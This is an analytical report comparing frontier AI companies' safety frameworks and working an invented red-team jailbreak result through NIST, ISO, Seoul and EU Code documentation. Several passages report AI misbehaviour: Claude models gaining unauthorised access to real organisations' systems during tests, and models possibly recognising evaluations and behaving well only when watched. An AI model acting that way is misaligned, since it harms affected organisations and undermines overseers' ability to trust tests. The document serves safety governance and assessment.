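Google DeepMind committed to sharing information with governments when a model reached one of its critical capability levels. OpenAI had no written requirement to tell any outside body if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. Unlike OpenAI, Z.ai had no public framework, but it had a formal policy of notifying a regulator in that situation. A company without a public framework may therefore still have a risk limit that outsiders cannot examine.

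Meta, for example, never signed the Code, so not all of these differences from it are broken promises. FLI based several of its Google DeepMind entries on version 2.0 of the company's framework, although version 3.0 was already out.

### Scores on the three questions

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had published one as promised in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more reviewed them all.

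Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, so low scores are unsurprising in a young industry. But they calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The table shows the results that bear most directly on the three questions.

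| Question | What the researchers looked for | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | Reasons to believe that thresholds and safeguards together keep residual risk within tolerance | Google DeepMind 50%, OpenAI and Meta 25%, six companies 10% or less |
| Acceptance | A procedure for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model | Six companies 75%, ten companies at least 50% |
| Acceptance | A policy of halting development if safeguards are inadequate | Four companies 50%, the other eight 25% or less |
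| Evidence | Proof that safeguards against misuse meet their thresholds | Six companies 25%, none higher |
| Evidence | Outside verification of those safeguards | OpenAI and G42 25%, Anthropic 10% |

Companies described their decision procedures much better than the limits those procedures were supposed to apply. No framework contained a measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

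The 75% scores for decision procedures also need some qualification, because Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, the people responsible for managing particular risks.

Some frameworks also allowed a company to relax its safeguards in response to its competitors' actions. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that the researchers scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. This is AI 800-1's idea of marginal risk, and it is reasonable for one company considered alone. But if every company used its least careful competitor as the baseline, standards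 could fall across the industry while each company could still describe its own contribution as small.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* defines one tier of biological and chemical risk by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's careless release in 2026 would not change the baseline.

The study also found that six companies had not kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework when the researchers made their count: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made the promise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier catalogued the common elements of the published policies but did not score the policies.

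### What the scores cannot show

A framework records what a company promises, which may be more or less than it does. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI had also removed specific capability thresholds from the framework before finalizing it, and Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

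A company may also score poorly despite testing its safeguards thoroughly if it publishes very little about the tests, perhaps because detailed commitments could expose it to lawsuits. The researchers defend these low scores on the grounds that they chose practices they believe developers should document publicly. That is a fair basis for judging accountability, but a score of 25% for evidence about safeguards does not mean that the safeguards are weak or that they work only a quarter of the time.

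The scores also measure whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. A company could get a high mark for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

Different methods can produce quite different rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Small gaps between companies in either ranking therefore mean little. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

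Anthropic's score is out of date because the researchers assessed version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company adopted version 3.0 in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, in addition to a system card for each new one. If a new model is significantly more capable, the company must discuss how it affects the previous Risk Report.

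This change brings Anthropic closer to stating residual risk, since a capability threshold doesn't measure the risk left after mitigations. But it may also make the company's decisions harder to predict, because an overall assessment leaves more room for judgement after the results are in. Limits are set beforehand to restrict that judgement.

### A template for the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the Code into company policy. METR wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer, with sample commitments and blanks to fill in. In many places it follows the Code's wording closely, changing "Signatories will" to "we will".

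The template is most useful where it makes a general requirement testable. For cyber offence, METR suggests a risk tier that begins when a model succeeds half the time on challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Models have improved a lot since the template was written, so a company using it today would probably also need a higher tier, because the Code requires at least one tier that the company's models have not reached.

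For biological and chemical weapons, one suggested condition of release is that thousands of hours of red-teaming fail to find a universal jailbreak. This is much stronger than a promise to test "appropriately", because two people testing for a fortnight could not meet it. The template's cyber tier calls only for "best-effort" refusal training and filtering, so the ransomware company could meet that condition with a filter that worked poorly, as long as it had tried hard to make it work.

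METR's section on accepting risk is less specific. It lists what the developer will consider, including test results, the probability and scale of harm, and a safety margin, and commits the developer to stopping if the risk is unacceptable, but it gives no general rule for deciding when a risk is acceptable. For overall risk, it points to rules elsewhere that could serve as examples, such as a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A company that copied the section without adding a rule would have a policy that resembled the Code but did not specify when to refuse a release.

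In the 18 November 2025 revision of its template, METR marks which passages come from the Code, which come from California's frontier AI law and which are additions. It also warns that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so a signatory that adopted the template unchanged would be relying on a text that METR does not believe meets that standard.

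### OpenAI's version of the same requirements

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the Framework it keeps under the Code. The summary addresses all three questions. It states that OpenAI assesses residual risk in light of its safeguards, deploys a model only if that risk is acceptable, and tests how well the safeguards work. It also states that the company documents why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might fail.

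The summary gives no figure for acceptable residual risk and no pass mark for safeguards. It does give an example of a safety margin: OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This precaution is sensible but allows only for uncertainty about capability. Under the Code, a margin must also allow for people finding new ways round the safeguards, and the example does not show how OpenAI does that.

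Some of OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's. The Code lets a signatory skip a six-monthly update to a Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. METR's template keeps all three conditions, but OpenAI's version mentions only "material" changes in capabilities. Giving an existing model access to a customer's bank account, for example, would let it do more damage without making it more capable. OpenAI also promises a separate update if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk, which might cover this case, but only if someone notices the increase.

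OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including evaluators. The Code requires independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. The full Framework that the AI Office receives may contain a firmer commitment, but OpenAI does not commit to external evaluation in the public summary.

The summary assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more on deployment decisions. According to the European Commission's analysis of risk responsibilities, signatories must describe in their Frameworks how they allocate all four responsibilities. The public summary identifies who oversees the process but not who owns each risk or who provides assurance.

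OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, is a more general account of how the company's work fits the Code. It mentions testing before release, system cards, a network of outside red-teamers and a programme that gives vetted cyber defenders access to advanced models. It contains no test results and no statement of residual risk. It says that OpenAI checks who gets access to its most capable cyber tools, but not how often those checks admit the wrong people. In the terms used earlier for the ransomware filter, the account supports the claim that the safeguards exist but gives no evidence that they work.

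### Why developers leave things out

The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has not published any. OpenAI says the field is too new and that monitoring after release handles many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. METR also left the manipulation tier blank in its template, which suggests that these tiers are hard to define. An influence campaign may consist of thousands of messages that look harmless one at a time, so monitoring patterns across accounts can reveal more than testing any single answer. But monitoring cannot inform the decision to first release a model, or cover copies that people run on their own computers.

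OpenAI gives a different reason for saying little about nuclear weapons, which is that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. METR's template leaves nuclear weapons out of its tier because nuclear material is hard to obtain, and leaves out radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people. Readers can check these reasons for thinking the risk is small, but evidence from classified testing would strengthen them. OpenAI plans to work with national security bodies on how to assess the risk.

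Cohere's reason is weaker. Stelling and colleagues report that the company set aside nuclear and radiological risks, and autonomous and self-replicating AI, because research on their likelihood is immature. Immature research leaves a risk uncertain, so it is not evidence that the risk is low. Google DeepMind similarly described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory to explain why it had not attached acceptance criteria to them. Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

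The guidance documents differ on whether such an explanation is enough. OpenAI's passage on manipulation is close to the record that NIST's generative AI profile suggests keeping for risks that can't be measured. The Code still requires a signatory to define a measurable tier, however good its explanation.

Companies also withhold details of results they do have. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI allows redactions for security or proprietary reasons, and xAI allows them for public safety, national security and intellectual property. Companies would help readers by giving the reason for each omission, since redactions for safety or security protect the public, while those for proprietary reasons mainly protect the company.

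### What recent model reports disclose

The table compares two Anthropic reports from the second half of 2026 with OpenAI's older GPT-5 system card, as described by FLI.

| Report | Before and after mitigations | Remaining risk | Who judged the risk | Evidence about mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 system card, August 2025 | A finding on dangerous capability, then a separate assessment of safeguards | Safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The Safety Advisory Group | Extensive red-teaming by third parties |
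| Anthropic, Risk Report, August 2026 | Separate claims about whether models are misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent the harm | Low, previously very low | Anthropic, with METR reviewing its argument | Evaluations of the system that monitors internal use |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, November 2026 | An update to the earlier assessment | Low | Anthropic | Automated audits of the model's behaviour |

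None of these entries is as complete as the statement the ransomware company would need, which would give the loss before safeguards, the loss after them and a limit to compare them with. The GPT-5 entry comes closest to separating capability from safeguards. OpenAI's advisory group found that the model had reached the company's High capability threshold, and another team then compiled a report on the safeguards. But "sufficiently minimize" is a standard, and meeting it does not show how much risk was left.

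Identifying a decision-maker seems to be easier. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic recorded that its Responsible Scaling Officer had overseen the decision on which protections the model needed. The person in that role could later be asked to explain the decision, whereas outsiders don't know whom to ask when a report attributes a judgement only to the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. If they did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The low overall risk from such misalignment therefore depends more on the misalignment being unlikely than on the safeguards.

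Invented figures show why that matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned in a way that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and safeguards would stop 60% of such catastrophes. The remaining risk is 0.4%. If the true chance of misalignment is 10%, the remaining risk is 4%, even though the safeguards are just as effective. The estimate is most sensitive to the chance of misalignment, which is also the hardest quantity to test, since a badly misaligned model might behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

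The report covers more than a release decision requires, since it includes an unreleased model, Model 2, as well as the released Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 back because it is specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. Including it is consistent with the Code, which applies to development and use as well as sale. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes sandboxes for models during research and close monitoring of those used internally.

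### Why Anthropic raised its estimate

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. The change reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. Companies should revise residual risk estimates when new evidence casts doubt on them, as Anthropic did here. However, the labels do not show how large the increase was.

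Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during tests. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, so isolating the test environment was a very important mitigation. The instructions for each test told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it online.

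Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. This is good evidence for giving outsiders access to underlying records, because Anthropic found its error while preparing them, before METR had read them.

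METR had much less information when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence presented, but could not check whether Anthropic had left out inconvenient results.

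Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions during the company's review, which is reassuring about this case. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows. If a company commissioned five reviews and blocked the two most critical, the reviewers who wrote the other three could all truthfully report that nothing was redacted. In the 2025 study, all twelve companies scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic has since made an announcement about independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

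### The rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

By November, Anthropic had a more capable model to assess. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicates that the new system card presents its update on alignment risk as a change from the earlier assessment. This avoids repetition, but readers need both documents to see the whole case. The August report also covered events only up to 15 July, so it was already partly out of date.

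Anthropic again rated the risk as low. It acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested affects the company's confidence that the model is safe. But cheema argues that the system card's confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear even how common that awareness was.

In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks them to act consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. Running the same audits with and without obvious signs of a test would show how closely Mythos 5.2 meets that standard, and so how much readers can rely on the low rating.

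## One test result taken through all seven documents

This example is invented because none of the published reports gives every figure needed to follow a test result through to a release decision. A developer has a model that must refuse a certain kind of dangerous request. Before testing, the developer decides that attackers may obtain the prohibited help in no more than 2% of attempts. A red team makes 300 attempts on the model without safeguards and 300 with the first safeguards in place. Engineers then fix a weakness found in the second round, and the team makes 300 new attempts on the repaired version.

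| Version | Successes in 300 attempts | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 186 | 62% | 56% to 68% |
| First safeguards | 24 | 8% | 5% to 12% |
| Repaired safeguards | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

The first safeguards clearly miss the limit. The repaired ones appear to meet it easily, at half the permitted rate.

### Whether 3 successes in 300 meet a limit of 2%

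A confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit a test result reasonably well. The true rate is the one the team would find if it could go on making similar attempts for ever. For the repaired version, the upper end is 2.9% because a model with that true rate would produce three or fewer successes in only 2.5% of such tests. The lower end is 0.2% because a model with that rate would produce three or more in only 2.5% of them. (This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method. The simpler formula in many textbooks works badly with so few successes, and here its lower end would be below zero.)

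The point estimate of 1% therefore meets the limit, but the upper end of the interval does not. The one that counts depends on how the developer worded its limit. If the wording doesn't specify, the developer can now choose the reading that lets it launch. The upper end is the better choice for a severe risk, because a developer that used the point estimate would pass any model with up to six successes in 300, and a model with a true rate of 3% would pass about one time in five.

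The intervals for the original and repaired safeguards do not overlap, which is good evidence that the repair improved them. The developer has weaker evidence that the improvement is large enough.

More attempts would narrow the interval. Nine successes in 900 attempts is also a rate of 1%, but the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.9%, entirely below the limit. With six in 600, the upper end would still be above the limit, at about 2.2%.

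However, the developer can't count on getting as few as nine. The table shows how often a model with a true rate of 1% would pass tests of different sizes.

| Attempts | Most successes that keep the upper end below 2% | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 20% |
| 900 | 9 | 59% |
| 1,500 | 19 | 88% |

Statisticians call this chance the power of a test. The European Commission's glossary to the Code lists measuring power as one way to show that an evaluation is accurate. The developer can calculate it before hiring the red team, and should fix the number of attempts at the same time. A team that keeps adding attempts until the upper end falls below 2% will pass some models that are over the limit.

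These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose the team had tried 30 methods ten times each, and all three successes came from one method. The evidence would then be closer to one working method out of 30, and the interval for the share of methods that work would run from about 0.1% to 17%. An attacker who learned the successful method might get help in 30% of attempts.

The count itself may be wrong. NIST warns that automated grading can introduce further error. If four of the 297 answers graded as failures actually gave real help, there would be seven successes, a rate of 2.3%, and even the point estimate would be over the limit. With so few successes, it is worth having two people grade every answer without knowing which version produced it, and reporting how often they agree.

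### From a success rate to a risk

Risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. A 1% success rate could mean one success in ten years if hardly anyone tries, or dozens a day on a popular service.

To estimate the risk, the developer needs the number of real attempts, the share of successes that lead to harm, and the severity of that harm. To estimate the number of attempts, NIST recommends considering how many malicious actors may exist and their motivation and capacity. A success may not lead to harm, because harming the public often takes a chain of tasks and a model helps with only some of them. For example, someone may get a useful answer but lack the equipment to act on it.

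Suppose people make 2,000 attempts a year, one success in 100 leads to a harmful incident, and each incident costs $50 million. At a success rate of 1%, the expected loss is:

2,000 × 1% × 1/100 × $50 million = $10 million a year

That means 20 successes a year and, on average, one incident every five years. Each percentage point on the success rate adds $10 million to the expected annual loss, which is $620 million without safeguards, $80 million with the first safeguards and $20 million at the 2% limit.

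The estimate for the repaired version changes a good deal if an assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | Real attackers' success rate | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers do as well as the red team did | 1% | $10 million |
| The true rate is at the upper end of the interval | 2.9% | $29 million |
| Attackers succeed three times as often as the red team did | 3% | $30 million |
| The true rate is at the upper end, and attackers succeed three times as often | 8.7% | $87 million |
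| Attackers do as well as the red team did, but make 10,000 attempts a year | 1% | $50 million |

The model stays within its limit only if real attackers succeed no more than twice as often as the red team did. Nine successes in 900 attempts would reduce the figure in the second row to $19 million but leave the third row unchanged. To learn how much better real attackers are, the developer needs a stronger red team or evidence from models already in use.

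In the last row, the success rate is still 1%, so the model passes even though the expected loss is two and a half times the $20 million that the developer had in mind. A developer that limits the success rate should therefore record how many attempts it assumed, and reconsider the limit if monitoring finds many more.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Where one answer is enough to do serious damage, a success rate per attacker over a stated period is more informative than a rate per attempt.

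### The four shortest records

The developer could write an entry for the AI RMF, the generative AI profile, ISO/IEC 23894 or the Seoul commitments in a few lines. The last column lists what each entry requires that the case does not include.

| Document | Record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Tolerance: 2% of attempts. Result: 3 successes in 300, interval 0.2% to 2.9%. Likelihood and magnitude: one $50 million incident every five years. Residual risk: $10 million a year, or $30 million if attackers succeed three times as often as the red team. | The benefits of release, the decision on whether to proceed, the executives responsible for it, and the information for buyers and users |
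| Generative AI profile | Minimum threshold for approval: no more than 2% of attempts succeed. Measured rates: 62%, 8% and 1%. Not measured: how much better real attackers are than the red team. | The approval decision, the trade-offs behind it, and whether the testers had helped to develop the model |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Treatment: safeguards, then a repair. Remaining risk: about $10 million a year. Confidence: low, because the number of attempts and the share that cause harm are assumptions. | Whether to retain the risk or treat it further, who is accountable, whom the developer consulted, and plans for review |
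| Seoul commitments | Threshold: 2% of attempts. Assessment: residual risk is below the threshold on the point estimate, but the test does not rule out a rate of 2.9%. | The reasons for choosing 2%, the process for proceeding, any outside input, and grounds for expecting the risk to stay below the threshold |

The AI RMF entry needs more than the success rate because MAP 5.1, according to NIST's crosswalk, calls for organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify. The missing list includes benefits because NIST's Playbook describes formally weighing negative risks against benefits as standard practice. The Playbook also suggests documenting who will re-verify the system after deployment. For this model, that person would need to know which 300 attempts the team made and be able to repeat them.

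According to the OECD, ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds sub-clauses where AI needs them. A developer that already keeps an ISO 31000 risk register may therefore be able to add the AI risk as another entry instead of creating a new form.

The pledge does not explicitly call for the 2.9% figure in the Seoul statement. Leaving it out would make the statement shorter and more reassuring, but a reader who saw only "below the threshold" would think the test had settled the question.

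### The AI 800-1 file

NIST's draft on misuse calls for much more about the test. The file for Practices 4.2 to 5.3 would look like this:

| Practice | Record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, red-teaming | Risk: people obtain prohibited help. Goal: obtain it. Result: 186, 24 and 3 successes in three rounds of 300 attempts. | The team's members, expertise, resources, time and access, and its own interpretation of the result |
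| 5.1, safeguards | The first safeguards cut the success rate from 62% to 8%, and the repair cut it to 1%. | A list of the individual safeguards |
| 5.2, remaining risk | $10 million a year if attackers match the red team, $30 million if they succeed three times as often. | The planned deployments, with the level of access and assessed risk for each |
| 5.3, deployment | The point estimate is within the 2% tolerance, but the upper end of the interval is not. | The basis for concluding that the developer has adequately managed the risk |

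NIST's example documentation for red-team exercises includes the team's interpretation of the results, which could change how a reader understands the 1%. The testers might report that they had run out of ideas by the second day and that all three successes were flukes. Or they might report that all three came on the last afternoon, from a new approach they had no time to develop. The second report would be a strong reason to extend the test.

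Judging the threefold multiplier in the risk estimate also requires details of the team. Three would be a reasonable guess for two generalists with a week to work, and probably too high for ten specialists with full knowledge of the safeguards.

### The treatment plan and its signatures

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a treatment plan but does not prescribe its form. The plan could follow the headings in clause 6.2, which requires organisations planning their AI objectives to determine what they will do, who will be responsible, when they will finish and how they will evaluate the results.

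| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | People obtain prohibited help from the model |
| Treatment | The first safeguards, followed by the repair |
| Planned result | A success rate of no more than 2%, judged by the upper end of the 95% interval |
| Verification | 3 successes in 300 attempts, interval 0.2% to 2.9%. The developer has not yet shown the planned result |
| Next step | A new round of 900 attempts on the same version |
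| Person responsible and completion date | Missing |
| Management's approval of the plan | Missing |
| Management's acceptance of the residual risk | Missing |

If the plan had required "a success rate of no more than 2% in testing", the same three successes would have been within the limit, and the developer could have skipped the next round. An auditor might accept either wording, but the developer should choose the stricter one before testing.

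Annex B of the standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, suggests that evaluation plans can include acceptable error rates. If a system cannot meet its documented criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the deficiencies in the system's intended use and performance requirements. This developer might narrow the intended use by offering the model only to vetted customers. It might also change the performance requirement by raising the limit to 3%, which would turn the failed verification into a pass without making anyone safer. In that case, the plan should show the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change.

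A manager could approve the further round of testing today and refuse to accept the residual risk until the results arrive. Before accepting that risk, the manager should see the $29 million and $30 million estimates as well as the $10 million one.

### The relevant parts of a Model Report

Suppose the model poses systemic risk, so the Code applies, and that the prohibited help falls under one of the risks the Code specifies, such as cyber offence.

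| Part of the report | Record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for proceeding, Measure 7.2 | None yet, because sampling error alone could put the success rate over the limit. | A justification with details of the safety margin, the conditions in which it would fail, and how the developer decided |
| Risk estimates, Measure 7.3 | One $50 million incident every five years. Expected loss: $10 million a year with safeguards, $620 million without. | Evidence that skilled attackers could not get more than 62% from the unprotected model |
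| Test results, Measure 7.3 | 186, 24 and 3 successes in 300 attempts on each version. | How the team ran and scored the attempts, its access and resources, and samples of inputs and outputs |
| Mitigations, Measure 7.3 | The first safeguards and the repair. | What each safeguard does, how robust it is under attack, and its limitations |
| External reports, Measure 7.4 | None. | A report from an independent evaluator, or a justification for relying on an exception |

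The 62% figure needs support because the Code requires full elicitation, and removing the safeguards is only part of that. If further training and better tools raised the rate to 90%, the comparison figure would be $900 million a year, and the developer would be relying on its safeguards more heavily than its report suggested.

With three successes among 300 attempts, the required minimum of five random samples has only about a 5% chance of including a success, so the AI Office would probably receive five refusals. The European Commission's text also requires any particular record of the model's behaviour that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk. The three successes surely qualify, so the developer should attach all of them.

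### Where one file passes and another fails

Whether the 1% result is low enough depends on which document the developer follows. Under the AI RMF, the developer could argue that a 1% rate does not exceed a 2% tolerance and so meets that part of MEASURE 2.6. It could make the same comparison under AI 800-1, where a safety margin is optional. Because the Code requires a margin, a signatory that fully allowed for sampling error would compare 2.9% with 2%, and could not find the risk acceptable on this test.

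A signed treatment plan could satisfy clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 while describing the red team only in enough detail for an auditor to establish its competence. That plan would lack detail that Practice 4.2 of AI 800-1 calls for, namely the team's composition, time and level of access. The developer could also complete every item in the AI 800-1 file without naming the person who accepted the risk, and an ISO auditor would then find no evidence of management's approval.

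A full Model Report goes to the AI Office, so a business that bought access to the model might never learn that 1% of attacks succeeded. A short notice to customers would help with MANAGE 1.4 of the AI RMF but would contain almost none of the evidence the AI Office needs.

An accurate Seoul statement could still fall short of the Code, because it compares a success rate with a threshold, while the Code requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. To derive that estimate from the success rate, the developer has to add the assumptions of 2,000 attempts, one incident per 100 successes and $50 million per incident, any of which a reader might dispute.

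### A single template

One record can serve all seven documents if it contains the most demanding version of each item. The template below uses the figures from the invented case, and its last column lists the documents for which each field matters most.

| Field | Entry for this case | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and people affected | Prohibited help from the model. Missing: who would suffer the harm | All seven |
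| Version, deployment and access | Repaired version. Missing: how people will reach it | AI 800-1, the Code |
| Limit, date set and reasons | 2% of attempts, set before testing, equivalent to $20 million a year. Missing: exact date and reasons | AI RMF, Seoul commitments, the Code |
| Rule for passing | The upper end of the 95% interval must be below 2% | ISO/IEC 42001, the Code |
| Safeguards | First safeguards and repair. Missing: a description of each and its limitations | AI 800-1, ISO/IEC 42001, the Code |
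| Test design | 300 attempts on each version. Missing: the team's skill, independence, time, resources and access, and how it graded answers | AI 800-1, the Code |
| Results | 186, 24 and 3 successes, with the last three attached in full. Missing: random samples and the team's own interpretation | AI 800-1, the Code |
| Remaining risk | One $50 million incident every five years, or $10 million a year, compared with $620 million without safeguards | All seven |
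| Assumptions and uncertainty | 2,000 attempts a year, one incident per 100 successes. Sampling error could raise the loss to $29 million, and better attackers could raise it to $30 million or more | AI 800-1, ISO/IEC 23894, the Code |
| Comparison with the limit | The point estimate passes and the upper end fails. Missing: a safety margin for better attackers and later changes | AI 800-1, Seoul commitments, the Code |
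| Outside input | None. Missing: an independent evaluation, or the reason for doing without one | Seoul commitments, the Code |
| Decision and reasons | Hold the release and make 900 new attempts. Missing: the benefits of release and the process for deciding | AI RMF, generative AI profile, AI 800-1, the Code |
| Signatures | Missing: names and dates for approving the plan and, separately, for accepting the residual risk | ISO/IEC 42001 |
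| Review | Reassess if a repeat test fails, a new attack method appears or attempts greatly exceed 2,000 a year. Missing: a date and a person responsible | AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, the Code |
| Disclosure | Missing: what buyers, users, authorities and the public will each receive | AI RMF, AI 800-1, Seoul commitments, the Code |

Before the red team starts, the developer should fill in the limit, the rule for passing and the planned number of attempts, and save a dated copy.

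Each serious risk and each deployment needs its own copy. The copies then feed into larger files, such as the statement of applicability under ISO/IEC 42001 and the judgement on overall systemic risk under the Code.

Any version for customers or the public that includes the 1% figure should also include the interval and the number of attempts. Adding them takes one line and would not help an attacker.
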